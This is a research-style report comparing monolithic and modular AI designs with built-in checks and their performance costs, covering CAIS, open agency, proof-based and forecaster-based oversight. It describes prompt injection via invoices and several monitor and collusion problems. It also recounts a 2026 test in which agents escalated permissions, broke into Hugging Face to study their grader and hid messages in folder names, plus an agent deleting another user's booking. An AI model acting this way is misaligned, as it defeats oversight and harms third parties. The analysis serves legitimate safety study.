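# Modular AI designs with built-in checks, and what they cost in performance

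## Monolithic AI, its alternatives, and how their cost is measured

Most advanced AI systems are monolithic, meaning that one large neural network, trained as a whole, perceives, plans and acts. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which are set during training by repeated small corrections. The finished network is a black box, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot read the steps between them. A modular design splits the work among parts called modules. Each module has a defined job and exchanges information with the others only through an interface, a fixed form such as text, code or a list of objects. Some modules are checks, which can inspect, block or send back what another module proposes. Engineers have built and tested many modular designs. How much capability and speed these designs lose,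 and how much money they cost, depend a good deal on what one measures and what one compares them with.

### How one network became the standard

Training a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, begins with pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and how it gradually forms its own features for representing them. A shorter stage, post-training, then adjusts the same network toward useful answers. Each stage has its own objective, such as predicting the next token (the unit of text a language model reads and writes). Engineers do not divide the network into separate parts for reading and deciding.

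In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) defined end-to-end training as gradient-based learning applied to a system as a whole. The procedure scores the final output, works out which small change to each weight would have improved the score, and makes all those changes together. This works only if every part of the system responds smoothly to small changes, so engineers design the parts that way. Glasmachers was sceptical of the method and reported simple experiments in which it learned inefficiently or failed.

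*A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that modular networks had advantages in many situations, but that the main trend was still toward monolithic ones. It attributed this mostly to the continued success of monolithic networks and partly to the lack of research on how a network could learn a good division into modules. In the experiments of *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022), modular networks beat monolithic ones by a small margin, and explicitly assigning each module its proper job helped.

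Voice assistants show how designer-chosen boundaries between modules can reduce performance. ChatGPT's earlier voice mode used three models in sequence. One turned audio into text, one answered in text, and one turned the answer back into audio. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), the average delay was 2.8 seconds with one language model in the middle and 5.4 seconds with a stronger one, and the middle model never received the speaker's tone or the background noise, because the transcript didn't include them. OpenAI then trained a single network end to end across text, images and audio, and the average delay fell to 0.32 seconds. Removing the boundaries may not account for all of that gain, since the new model was also much faster than its predecessor on plain text.

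Commercial products are rarely pure monoliths. ChatGPT combines several models with filters, web access and other software. When GPT-5 came out, a router chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned at length, though OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) already described a plan to merge the two into a single model. How monolithic a product is depends on how much one network can do before anything else checks its work.

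### An invoice agent, built twice

Suppose a firm wants an AI agent, a model that uses software tools in a loop, to read and pay incoming invoices. In the monolithic version, one model has access to the inbox, the purchase records and the bank login. It opens each invoice, decides whether the firm owes the money, and pays if it does.

A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no formal way to tell them apart, so a line hidden in an invoice can act as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test environment for it. In one of the banking tasks, the agent must pay a bill stored in a text file, and one of the attacker's goals is to make the agent send as much money as possible to their own account.

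A single model with full access can also misjudge an honest-looking request. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 12 recent models on office tasks with such requests. In one task, an accounts-payable supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The standing limit is 100,000, but a notice in the company's records lowers it to 50,000. The agent should refuse in the version where the notice is already in force, and approve in the version where it takes effect later. The experimenters left an enforcement check out of the company's software so that prohibited actions could succeed. Across all tasks, agents avoided the action in 88.0 percent of cases where it was prohibited, and got both versions right in 79.1 percent of pairs. In a follow-up with six models, agents went ahead in 3.5 percent of runs when the records denied permission and in 10.3 percent when the deciding records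 were missing. Four privacy tasks account for most of that difference, so it may be smaller for payments.

The modular version of the invoice agent has four parts. A reader opens the invoice and fills in four fields: supplier, amount, account number and due date. It has no other tools. A planner sees those fields and the purchase orders, but not the invoice, and proposes a payment. A reviewer without access to the bank compares the proposal with the firm's register of suppliers, then approves it, blocks it or sends it back. The payer is a short piece of ordinary software that holds the bank login. It carries out approved payments up to $5,000 and refers anything larger to a person. An instruction hidden in the invoice now reaches only the reader, which can at worst fill in a field wrongly. The reviewer should catch a false account number. An insider who can forge both the purchase order and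 the register entry would still get paid, up to $5,000 at a time.

Separation of roles assigns proposing, reviewing and acting to different parts of a system, so that none can do all three alone. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, builds on the same rule under its older name, separation of duties. In its design, a party that can propose an action may not authorise it, and a process that can read private data may not send it. One model proposes a risky action, and another model, which has no tools, judges it.

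### Four families of alternative

Designs that divide the system into roles, like the four-part invoice agent, address the concentration of power in a monolith, where one deceived or mistaken model can pass an error all the way to the bank. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a survey of self-driving systems, reports that engineers can trace errors in a modular design to one module and replace parts separately. It also reports that modular designs need extra computation and that mistakes in an early module spread to later ones. In the invoice agent, for example, if the module that reads invoices mistakes a seven for a one, the planner can't check the number because it doesn't have the invoice.

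Dividing the work among several models leaves each one as opaque as before. Other designs address this by making the network itself readable. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying problem, which is that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The remedies they survey include training methods that keep the network sparse, for instance by holding most of its weights at zero, so that there are fewer connections to trace. If an invoice agent were readable, an auditor could check whether it based a payment on the purchase order or on something irrelevant in the letterhead. Many current models write out a chain of thought, the reasoning a language model produces before it answers or acts, but this reveals only part of how they work, and even that can be lost as models change.

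Another weakness is entanglement. Luthra (2026), in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, notes that large networks tend to hold many functions in the same weights, so changing one part can have unintended effects elsewhere. In compartmentalized designs, developers train the network to keep a chosen body of knowledge or skill in a known set of weights, which they can then remove or lock. A firm could run the invoice agent without whatever it had learned about setting up new payees. Mixture-of-experts models also divide the network, using only some of their sub-networks for each input, but Luthra observes that they are often still trained end to end. In that case, no developer has decided what each expert holds.

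The remaining family adds an independent check to an unchanged model. This addresses the monolith's ability to act before anyone else has reviewed the action, and it is the easiest design to adopt because the developer does not have to change the network or its access. The four-part agent's reviewer is also a check, but that agent's planner does not have the bank login. When a firm adds a monitor to the single-model agent, the model keeps the login, so a payment the monitor misses goes through.

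A check is less useful the more often it fails on the same cases as the model it checks. Suppose the planner misses one forged invoice in ten, and so does the reviewer. If their errors are independent, one forgery in a hundred gets past both. But if they run on the same model and miss the same forgeries, one in ten still gets through and the reviewer adds nothing. This problem, called correlated failure, can occur in any design in which one model checks another.

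### What a design can cost

The performance cost of a design is what it loses in task success, speed or money compared with the best unrestricted design. Much of the literature calls this cost an "alignment tax", "safety tax" or "capability tax". LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* uses the first two names for the extra developer time, extra compute or lost performance that comes with making a system behave as intended. It places real cases between no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, and a maximum tax, where making the system safe removes all of its performance.

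In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike separates lost performance from development expense and delayed release. He proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computation the safer model needs to regain its old score. If the model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30 percent (the essay says 40, which counts the first answer as well).

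Several measures recur in the experiments:

- Task success is the share of all tasks that end correctly, attacks included.
- Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks a system completes when nobody is attacking it.
- Latency is the time from request to result.
- Running cost appears as tokens or money per task.
- Training compute matters most for readable and compartmented networks. Researchers sometimes report it as a compute ratio, the fraction of a standard model's training compute that would have given the standard model the same score.
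- A false alarm is a check stopping something harmless.

A guard that blocks most attacks can also reduce the number of ordinary tasks a system completes. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, reports tests of guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks. One guard cut successful attacks from 16 of 64 to 4, but it also cut completed ordinary tasks from 23 to 13. With another guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the system completed 22 ordinary tasks. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that much of the loss came from the particular guard rather than from having a guard at all.

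The table compares the two invoice agents over a month with 980 genuine invoices and 20 forged ones. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure (invented figures) | Single model | Four parts |
|---|---|---|
| Task success, all 1,000 invoices | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| Benign utility: genuine invoices paid correctly | 960 of 980 (98.0%) | 931 of 980 (95.0%) |
| False alarms: genuine invoices stopped | 5 | 39 |
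| Forged invoices paid | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Latency per invoice | 20 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Tokens per invoice | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Model cost per month, at $5 per million tokens | $50 | $150 |
| Extra training compute | none | none |

The four-part agent uses three times as many tokens, and its benign utility is three percentage points lower. The drop in utility costs more than the extra tokens, even though it looks like the smaller change. The tokens add $100 a month, while the 34 additional false alarms add $170, since each takes ten minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour. The added 40 seconds hardly matter for a bill due in 30 days, but they would make the agent unusable for approving card payments at a till.

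Task success is the least helpful measure here because it counts paying a forged invoice and delaying a genuine one as the same mistake. The four-part design pays 5 percent of forgeries instead of 50 percent. If the average forgery is worth $2,000, that saves about $900 per forgery received, so the design covers its monthly cost of $270 once the firm receives roughly one forgery every three months.

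### Compared with what?

The table compares two designs built on the same model, which isolates the effect of the safety measure. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a study of safety training across languages, therefore compares each safety-trained model with the same model before that training. Otherwise, a model's existing weakness in some language could be mistaken for an effect of the training. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a defence for agents, also makes a same-model comparison. It reports benign utility of 85.1 percent with the defence and 82.7 percent without it, so by this measure the defence did not reduce task completion.

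A baseline that uses the same model can still have a different token budget. If the single invoice model gets the same 30,000 tokens, processes each invoice three times and takes the majority result, it might pay 970 genuine invoices correctly (again an invented figure). The four-part design then loses four points of benign utility instead of three.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a team of the company's Claude models beat a single one by 90.2 percent on an internal research test. It also reports that such teams use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about 4 times as many. On a separate web-browsing test, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in scores. The 90.2 percent gain therefore combines the effect of using a team with the effect of using more tokens.

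Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies of such teams to separate the two effects. In 123 comparisons, the team had beaten a single model answering once, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and put its answers to a vote. In one study, accuracy averaged 67.0 percent for a single answer, 71.5 percent for a debate among five copies of the model, and 74.7 percent for a vote among five answers without debate. The debate was therefore 4.5 points better than a single answer but 3.2 points worse than the vote. The general finding is weaker because most of the 53 advantages that disappeared could have been due to chance in the first place, and because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so they were not a random sample.

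The rule that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes is useful well beyond teams. It tracks six resources: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, latency, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. No experiment can equalise all six, so researchers should declare beforehand which ones they will match. A claimed gain then counts only against a baseline that used at least as much of those resources, and a baseline that did as well without using more of them rules the gain out. In safety designs, extra resources can hide a loss in performance. If a four-part agent uses three times as many tokens as a single pass and only matches its results, the extra tokens may be making up for performance lost by dividing the agent.

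The hardest baseline to match is the best system available, which is also the one buyers care about. Zhao and Lin's models got both versions of a task right between 56.3 and 92.6 percent of the time. Differences that large between models can far exceed the performance lost by adding a check. If a safe design works only with an older or smaller model, its users also lose the difference in performance between that model and the best one available, which a same-model comparison doesn't measure.

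### Kinds of evidence

The rest of this report starts with published designs and theoretical arguments. Given their assumptions, these can show what dividing a system makes possible and where some performance must be lost, but they don't measure the loss. Experiments on readable and compartmented networks measure it under training conditions the researchers control, though it is still unclear whether results from small networks carry over to large ones. Tests of agents and teams use capable models on artificial tasks, where the baseline problem is worst. Deployed monitors, cars and robots provide evidence from real use, but companies change many things at once and choose what to publish.

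## Proposed designs that divide an AI system into roles

An agent that pays invoices needs only four parts. Several researchers have proposed separating roles in the same way for much larger tasks and for AI systems more capable than people, where a bad plan could do far more damage than a false payment. Nobody has built any of these designs in full. They differ mainly in how they evaluate plans (with rival models, a mathematical proof, a forecast or a market) and in how often a person has to make a decision.

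### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed Comprehensive AI Services. He treats advanced AI as a growing pool of services, each of which does some kind of task. One translates, another designs machine parts, and another predicts whether people would approve of a result. The pool is comprehensive because it includes services that build new ones when no existing service can do a job. Early writing on AI risk mostly imagined advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself, makes its own plans and carries them out.

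This scheme moves self-improvement out of the product. A translation service, for example, does not rewrite itself while it translates, because a separate development process gathers experience, trains a better version and releases it. People guide this work and choose which services to build, and other AI systems criticise and monitor the results. The scheme still includes agents, as one type of product with a bounded job.

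Drexler claims that the model solves a range of safety problems "without sacrificing efficiency or generality". He argues that a single general agent would need all the same abilities. To improve itself, it would need the equivalent of an internal AI research laboratory, and to be general, it would need the equivalent of every service and a way to coordinate them. Combining all this in one agent would save no work, and one set of goals would then have to motivate every useful task.

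The argument is fairly convincing about generality. It is weaker on efficiency, because two systems with the same functions can differ a lot in how efficiently they pass information between those functions. Critics had already said that a structured system would be expensive to develop. Drexler answered that engineers build components and combine them, as they were doing in 2019, rather than starting with a universal system and dividing it. One of his examples was a voice-input system with separate components for recognising speech and interpreting its meaning. ChatGPT's voice mode had that structure until OpenAI replaced it with a single, faster network in 2024. One case doesn't refute the general claim, but it shows that combining components can stop being the best method once engineers learn to train the whole system together.

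Drexler also lists dangers that remain. People could use the services to build the kind of agent he wants to avoid, or to cause harm directly. Services that interact closely could start to behave like a single agent even if nobody designed them to. He also sees no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents.

### The open agency model

Comprehensive AI Services describes an industry more than a machine. In February 2023 Drexler narrowed the idea to a design for carrying out one large task, the open agency model, which borrows its structure from human organisations. It works in five steps:

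1. People state a goal, perhaps with a budget and some precedents, and several different generative models propose plans.
2. Other models criticise and compare the plans.
3. People choose a plan, with the critics' advice.
4. Agents with narrow jobs carry it out in small stages, each with its own budget and deadline.
5. Separate systems monitor spending, milestones and compliance and report to people, who can revise the plan.

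This division of work follows Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which gives the clearest account of each role. Because one component writes the plan and another carries it out, the plan has to be written in a form the second component can use. People can usually read it too, and Drexler suggests rejecting plans that come with poor explanations. A readable plan can still be misleading, so the critics have to look for what it leaves out.

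The most capable system available could fill any role in Drexler's design, so the design sets no ceiling on capability. He writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". *Role Architectures Applying LLMs to Consequential Tasks*, which he published a month later, proposes filling the roles with language models, including poorly aligned ones. However, a firm that gives every role to the same model risks correlated failure.

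Drexler accepts that a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for driving a car or playing a board game. For work that combines many skills over months or years, he argues that merging planning, decisions, execution, reporting and auditing into one opaque process would have its own drawbacks, and that "any gains in simplicity would be illusory". He gives no figures, but one of his examples, drug development, helps show where the drawbacks would arise.

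### One drug, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a company wants a daily pill that slows a chronic kidney disease. Its managers write a prompt that states this goal, a budget of $300 million, a deadline of eight years and the side effects they will not accept.

Four generative models write five plans each. Some plans modify an existing drug, and others start from a newly discovered protein. Five critics then review all twenty. One checks only for toxicity, another checks for flaws in the trial statistics, and the rest check cost, manufacturing and regulation. The toxicity critic flags that the cheapest plan skips a standard heart-safety test, and the plan is no longer the cheapest once the test is added. The managers read the three best plans, with the objections attached, and pick one.

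One agent designs up to 500 candidate molecules and then stops. Another orders laboratory tests from approved suppliers and can spend up to $2 million. A third drafts the protocol for the first trial in people but can't start the trial, which the company's doctors, an ethics board and the regulator must approve. No agent can raise its own budget. A monitoring system takes results directly from the laboratories, so it doesn't depend on what the agents report. In month fourteen it finds liver damage in rats. The managers send the finding back to the generators, and planning restarts with an added constraint.

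If each plan costs $500 in computing and each review costs $100, one round of planning costs $20,000. Stopping one bad plan before it uses up the laboratory budget would save enough to pay for a hundred such rounds. A few days of the managers' time hardly matter over eight years. Drexler's claim looks right for this kind of task, or at least the checks look cheap. The same procedure would be too slow for a driver who has half a second to brake.

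The design can still lose information when work passes from one role to the next. The molecule designer receives only the written plan, so it misses anything the planning model worked out about the protein but didn't write down. An experiment could measure this loss by having one model do both jobs and comparing the results.

Choosing among plans also steers the outcome less than one might expect. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler's 2023 essay, points out that picking one proposal out of *N* conveys log₂ *N* bits of information about what the chooser wants. Four billion proposals would give 32 bits, or four bytes, while a serious plan takes up kilobytes. The twenty drug plans give 4.3 bits. The commenter would rather have people repeatedly compare plans in pairs, because each comparison adds another bit. The managers in the example convey more than 4.3 bits, since they also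 set constraints and send findings back. But the quality of the plan must come mostly from the generators, and a critic's written objection probably helps more than the final choice.

### Replacing the critics with a proof

In December 2022 David "davidad" Dalrymple proposed a stricter design in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. AI services build a formal model of the relevant part of the world from scientific data, and people review it piece by piece, as programmers review code. Other services help the people affected state, in the same formal language, what they want and what they want to rule out. Another system searches for a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation. A checker then tries to prove that the policy keeps the forbidden outcomes unlikely. A bargaining procedure selects a policy that balances the interests of the groups affected, and their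 representatives vote on whether to deploy it. Once deployed, the policy delegates detailed work to short-lived policies with narrow tasks. It also has a time limit, perhaps a few decades.

The world model is a whole set of probability distributions, which should include something close to the truth. Call the set 𝒫. In simplified form, a policy π passes if

max over *P* in 𝒫 of *P*(harm | π) ≤ ε

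where ε is the highest risk people will accept. Suppose three distributions in the set put the chance of harm at 0.1, 0.3 and 2 percent, and the limit is 1 percent. The average is 0.8 percent, which would pass, but the checker goes by the worst case and rejects the policy. The hope is that any plan with a hidden harm will look harmful in at least one distribution. The price is that a wider set also rules out more good policies, so caution about the model turns directly into lost performance.

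The checker can use powerful AI to find proofs faster. A bad suggestion wastes computing time but can't make a false proof valid. The checker has an advantage over a panel of critics because it doesn't share the planner's blind spots, though it does inherit every mistake in the world model.

Dalrymple's plan assumes that people can fully understand a world model that is good enough for the job, that a set of formal conditions can capture safety well enough, that verification will become feasible in time, and that time limits can keep a policy from locking in its effects. He expects that if one of these assumptions is wrong, this will become clear before deployment. That seems least certain for the safety conditions, since a list that omits an important harm can look complete until the harm occurs.

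Dalrymple cites MuZero, a game-playing program that plans against a model of the game and could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go, as evidence that separation need not reduce capability. But MuZero's developers trained its parts together, and its world model isn't readable, as he acknowledges. The example therefore supports planning against a model, but it is little evidence of how much capability would be lost by making the model readable. In 2024 Dalrymple said the draft had been largely superseded by Safeguarded AI, his research programme at the British funding agency ARIA. He still regards the programme as an open agency architecture.

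### Replacing the proof with a forecast

Scientist AI, a design by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, has a forecaster assess an agent's proposed actions before the agent takes them. Forecasting requires less than a formal model of the world an organisation acts in, which few organisations have. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe the design's core as a powerful Predictor that estimates probabilities and does not pursue outcomes. Software around it, called the scaffold, receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes actions. Before any consequential action, the Predictor estimates the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty. A deployment layer compares these estimates with thresholds that people have set. The action then goes ahead, waits for further checks or a person's approval, or is replaced by a safer alternative.

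Two features of the training should keep the Predictor disinterested. Developers score it on how well its estimates fit the evidence, never on what happens after someone uses them, so influencing events would not improve its score. They also attach sources and context to human writing before training on it. When a company says that its product is safe, the Predictor learns that the company said so, without assuming that the claim is true.

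Lu and Bengio give the example of an agent that wants to install a software patch, which might fix a flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new vulnerability. As a hypothetical illustration, suppose an agent proposes 1,000 patches, 900 with a 0.2 percent chance of causing an outage and 100 with a 3 percent chance, and the Predictor estimates every risk correctly. A threshold of 1 percent blocks the 100 riskier patches, which on average prevents three outages and delays 97 harmless patches. The other 900 patches still cause an average of 1.8 outages. Even perfectly accurate risk estimates lead to false alarms, because they give only the probability that a patch will cause an outage. Whether preventing three outages justifies delaying 97 harmless patches depends on what the service does.

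Lu and Bengio place the Predictor inside a larger assurance architecture, a set of checks around the whole agent. People define the agent's goals, limits and unacceptable harms, and say which decisions need their approval. A harness, the software that controls the agent's tools, permissions and network access, enforces those limits. Other checks establish whether an action is authorised and has the intended target. The harness can then permit the action, restrict it, request a new plan, refer the action to a person or switch to a safe fallback. A separate monitor receives a copy of the agent's activity through a one-way channel, so the agent can't alter what the monitor records.

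Forecasting harm may not be enough, as a case in Lu and Bengio's paper shows. An Australian user asked an OpenClaw agent running on Claude whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The booking system didn't check whether people were cancelling their own reservations. The agent tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue, and then couldn't restore the booking. A Predictor might reasonably rate the harm as small, but a check on whose reservation it was would still have stopped the action. Lu and Bengio report no false-alarm rate, latency or running cost for the combined system.

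### Markets and institutions

All of these designs assume that someone is in charge of the whole system. Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025) considers the case where nobody is. It suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that cooperate and trade skills. This is close to Drexler's worry about interacting services. The paper proposes controlled markets for such agents, with audits, reputation records and human oversight.

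*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) proposes organizing a single AI system as a market. Five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, compete for computing resources, and those that perform well earn more. Clear boundaries between modules work like property rights, since they let people trace a success or failure to one module. A link between the rules and exploration modules penalizes unchecked exploration. People choose the modules and their boundaries, set the parameters of the competition and monitor the result.

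Chai's most useful idea about performance overhead comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who asked why firms exist if markets are efficient. By analogy, a module should grow until coordinating its parts takes as many resources as dealing with other modules. Conflicts stay hidden if there are too few modules, while competition among too many uses more resources than it gains. This implies that there is a best number of modules, but it doesn't tell designers what that number is.

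The argument is less convincing on ethics. A module might gain more by cheating than by complying, just as a factory may save money by polluting. Chai responds by counting rules and norms as part of the market. But someone still has to set the penalty high enough to deter cheating, and the redefinition doesn't help with that.

| Design | Who proposes | Who judges | Who acts | Where people decide |
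|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI Services | Planning and development services | Critics and monitors | Task-specific services | What to build and use |
| Open agency model | Competing generators | Competing critics | Agents with budgets and deadlines | Which plan to adopt or revise |
| Open agency architecture | A policy search | A proof checker | The approved policy and its short-lived helpers | World model, forbidden outcomes, deployment |
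| Scientist AI with assurance | The scaffold | Predictor and other checks | The agent, through its harness | Limits in advance, then referred cases |
| Institutional design | Competing modules | Competition and the rules module | Modules that win resources | Boundaries, parameters, monitoring |

The factor in the last column largely determines how slow a design is. The open agency model waits for people whenever a plan is chosen. Dalrymple's architecture needs an enormous amount of human work before it starts and little afterwards. With Scientist AI, the delay depends on how many actions cross the threshold, so a poorly calibrated Predictor would make the system slower as well as less safe.

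### Does one part hold all the danger?

In July 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, argued that dividing AI into services cannot avoid the main problem. In his view, either the division leaves out the core of intelligence and the services are too weak to matter, or one compartment has enough general intelligence to raise the whole alignment problem again. He addressed the argument to an "Imaginary Eric" and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real Eric.

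Drexler replied that his model never assumed limited intelligence, and that his claim was about collusion, which he considers fragile under conditions that are natural to set up. He attributed the objection to "GTP-Nate", apparently an AI imitation of Soares, so neither man was answering the other directly. Drexler thus accepts that a compartment may hold a very capable AI, but he and Soares disagree about what it would do in a narrow role.

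Soares expects that at some point an AI's abilities will suddenly start to generalise widely, while the training that kept its behaviour in line will not. After that, a planner could pursue its own aims and write plans that fool the critics. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that bounded tasks give a system no reason to seek power, since finishing a job on time and within budget is not an open-ended goal.

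A recent incident counts against relying on a narrow goal to limit the means an agent uses. In tests that OpenAI ran in 2026, each agent's task was only to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret code. Lu and Bengio recount how agents gained extra permissions, reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the automated grader worked. The incident is weaker evidence against the open agency model as a whole, because these agents planned and acted without anyone else approving their plans.

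In Dalrymple's architecture, the policy search would be the dangerous component, and the proof is there to contain it. This design can fairly be criticized for avoiding the hardest problem, which is to build an AI that people could safely defer to forever, though avoiding it may be enough for a system with a limited task and a time limit. But a commenter on Dalrymple's essay points out that anything able to find such a policy will also tend to exploit any gaps in the specification.

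### Collusion

Drexler's answer to Soares works only if the system's parts don't collude. Drexler writes that many researchers assume several superintelligent systems would inevitably collude and act as one. Roughly, the argument supposes that twenty systems, all far smarter than people, would each get more of what they want by cooperating than by exposing one another, even if their goals differ. Each can predict what the others will do and cooperate with those likely to reciprocate. People can't make such predictions about the systems, so the systems don't include them. A designer who sets up incentives for betrayal would then have to outwit twenty better strategists.

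*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* replies by listing conditions that make collusion easier. Collusion is easier when the actors are few and similar, communicate freely, meet repeatedly and can observe one another's actions. It is also easier when it can survive one actor defecting and when all the actors know that these conditions hold. Drexler argues that good engineering already favours the opposite conditions, because developers want varied proposals and hostile critics, restrict communication to avoid unwanted dependencies, and can use fixed models that remember nothing from earlier rounds. In the drug example, a planner that hides a flaw succeeds only if all five critics stay silent. Each critic sees the plan once, is trained to find faults and has no other contact with the planner.

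These conditions reduce performance, by an amount Drexler does not estimate. Suppose any one of the five critics can stop a plan, and each wrongly objects to 5 percent of good plans. If their errors are independent, together they will stop about 23 percent of good plans. The simplest way to get five strong critics is to run five copies of the best model, but their similarity makes collusion easier. A firm that wants variety has to give some roles to its second- or third-choice model.

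The 2026 incident also shows how hard it is to restrict communication. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work independently, but according to Lu and Bengio, the agents discovered they could leave notes for one another in a shared service for installing software. OpenAI erased the notes when it rebuilt the service, and the agents then began writing messages in folder names. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group, which is a problem for an argument that relies on self-interest to break up coalitions.

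This did not test Drexler's full list, because the agents had similar tasks and months of access to a shared channel, and none had the job of catching the others. It is still the best available evidence on the point, and it suggests that designers should verify that communication is restricted rather than assume it.

### Pressure to merge the parts

Even if a divided design is safe, an undivided one can outcompete it. Soares expects less careful developers to build powerful undivided systems before the divided ones can do much good. Commercial pressure also favors undivided systems. The essayist Gwern gives the example of stock trading, where a firm has microseconds to act and would rather own a machine that makes money than one that gives excellent advice.

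*Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022) answers that the trading system doesn't have to improve itself while it trades, because a separate process can improve it, and there is little pressure to turn that process into an agent. The trading system could also deal only in patterns of numbers, with nothing in its training to make it care about the world those numbers describe. This reply is sensible, but it concedes part of the point, because for fast work the firm merges judging with acting and separates only improving from acting.

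Drexler claimed in a 2019 report that competition gives firms little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. That is plausible for decisions that take weeks anyway. But he also thought that someone would probably build general agents unless others actively prevented it.

Practice since then partly supports both sides. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* notes that systems with many components have become dominant. But developers usually combine components to raise performance. Ten agents that share one password have no separation of roles, so their success is little evidence of whether firms will accept checks that slow them down. The merged voice assistant suggests that resistance to merging components will be weakest in products where information is lost between them and users notice the delay.

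### Is the single agent a straw man?

In another long comment under *The Open Agency Model*, a reader objects that Drexler compares a carefully designed agency with a carelessly designed agent. A developer could also give a single agent a budget, a deadline and a requirement to write out its plan, and general AI will probably have several components anyway. The commenter argues that having many parts doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since corporations and totalitarian regimes consist of many people and their goals can be very hard to change. Even if every component is well behaved, the whole system may drift towards an outcome nobody wants. A written plan may also be deceptive, so the commenter wants developers to examine the model's internal activity while it writes the plan. The commenter adds that closer study could show the reverse of Drexler's claim that merging the roles would be costly.

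Much of this is right, and Drexler can't easily object, since he says himself that the model describes roles. A single agent with an external budget, a written plan and an independent reviewer is already close to being an open agency. Whether limits are enforced inside or outside the model matters more than the number of components. An agent told to spend no more than $2 million can ignore or misread that instruction, but it can't overspend if its bank account holds only $2 million.

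### What argument can settle without measurement

To refute the claim that highly capable AI must plan and act as a single agent, it is enough to describe one coherent design in which it doesn't. Drexler's work does this reasonably well, but it doesn't follow that the design will be safe, or work without much loss of performance, once someone builds it. The opposing claim that capable systems will inevitably collude is also very strong, and nobody has proved it.

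Drexler's model depends on critics whose errors differ from the planner's, Dalrymple's on a complete enough list of harms, and Scientist AI on forecasts that stay accurate when an agent proposes something unusual. Experimenters should test each of these conditions, because any of them could fail while the rest of the design works as described.

Neither Drexler nor his critics have measured how much separating or merging the roles reduces performance, so the claim that merging reduces it more is untested. A fair test would run the same project with the same models and token budget, once with separate roles and once without. Theory can sometimes estimate the loss if its assumptions are exact enough to calculate with. For example, the estimate that five critics would stop 23 percent of good plans depends on their errors being independent.

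## Theoretical arguments on whether dividing a system costs performance

The simplest argument that dividing a system must reduce its performance is about information. Someone with a full document can do anything a reader of its summary can do, because they can write the summary themselves and work from that. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) proves a version of this for groups of AI agents whose outputs feed one final decision. However errors are scored, the best decision rule based on every agent's output does at least as well as the best rule based only on what others passed along, because an interface can lose useful information but can't create any.

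Losses also build up over several handovers. Liu and colleagues describe a yes-or-no answer by its bias, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for an answer that is always right. An answer that is right 90 percent of the time has a bias of 0.8. If each handover preserves 90 percent of the bias, five handovers leave a bias of 0.8 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.47, so the final answer is right only 74 percent of the time. A chain can make up for this loss only if new evidence enters it, for example from a database lookup or a test.

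The theorem compares the best possible decision rules, which real models don't follow. The planner in the invoice agent never sees the invoice, so it misses the letterhead as well as any hidden instruction. A perfect decision-maker would ignore the instruction, but a language model might obey it, in which case the system does better without the information.

Training a module on its own can also optimise it for the wrong measure. Suppose one invoice reader gets 1 field in 100 wrong, spread evenly over supplier, amount, account number and due date, while a second gets 2 in 100 wrong, but only due dates. A developer who scores the readers by field accuracy will choose the first. Over 1,000 invoices, the first reader gets about 20 amounts or account numbers wrong, while the second gets none of those wrong but misreads 80 due dates. End-to-end training would favour the second reader, because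 the score depends on the payment rather than the fields. A developer could get the same result by giving amounts more weight, but would first have to work out which errors matter. That is easy for invoices but hard for a module whose output is, say, a research plan.

### The bitter lesson

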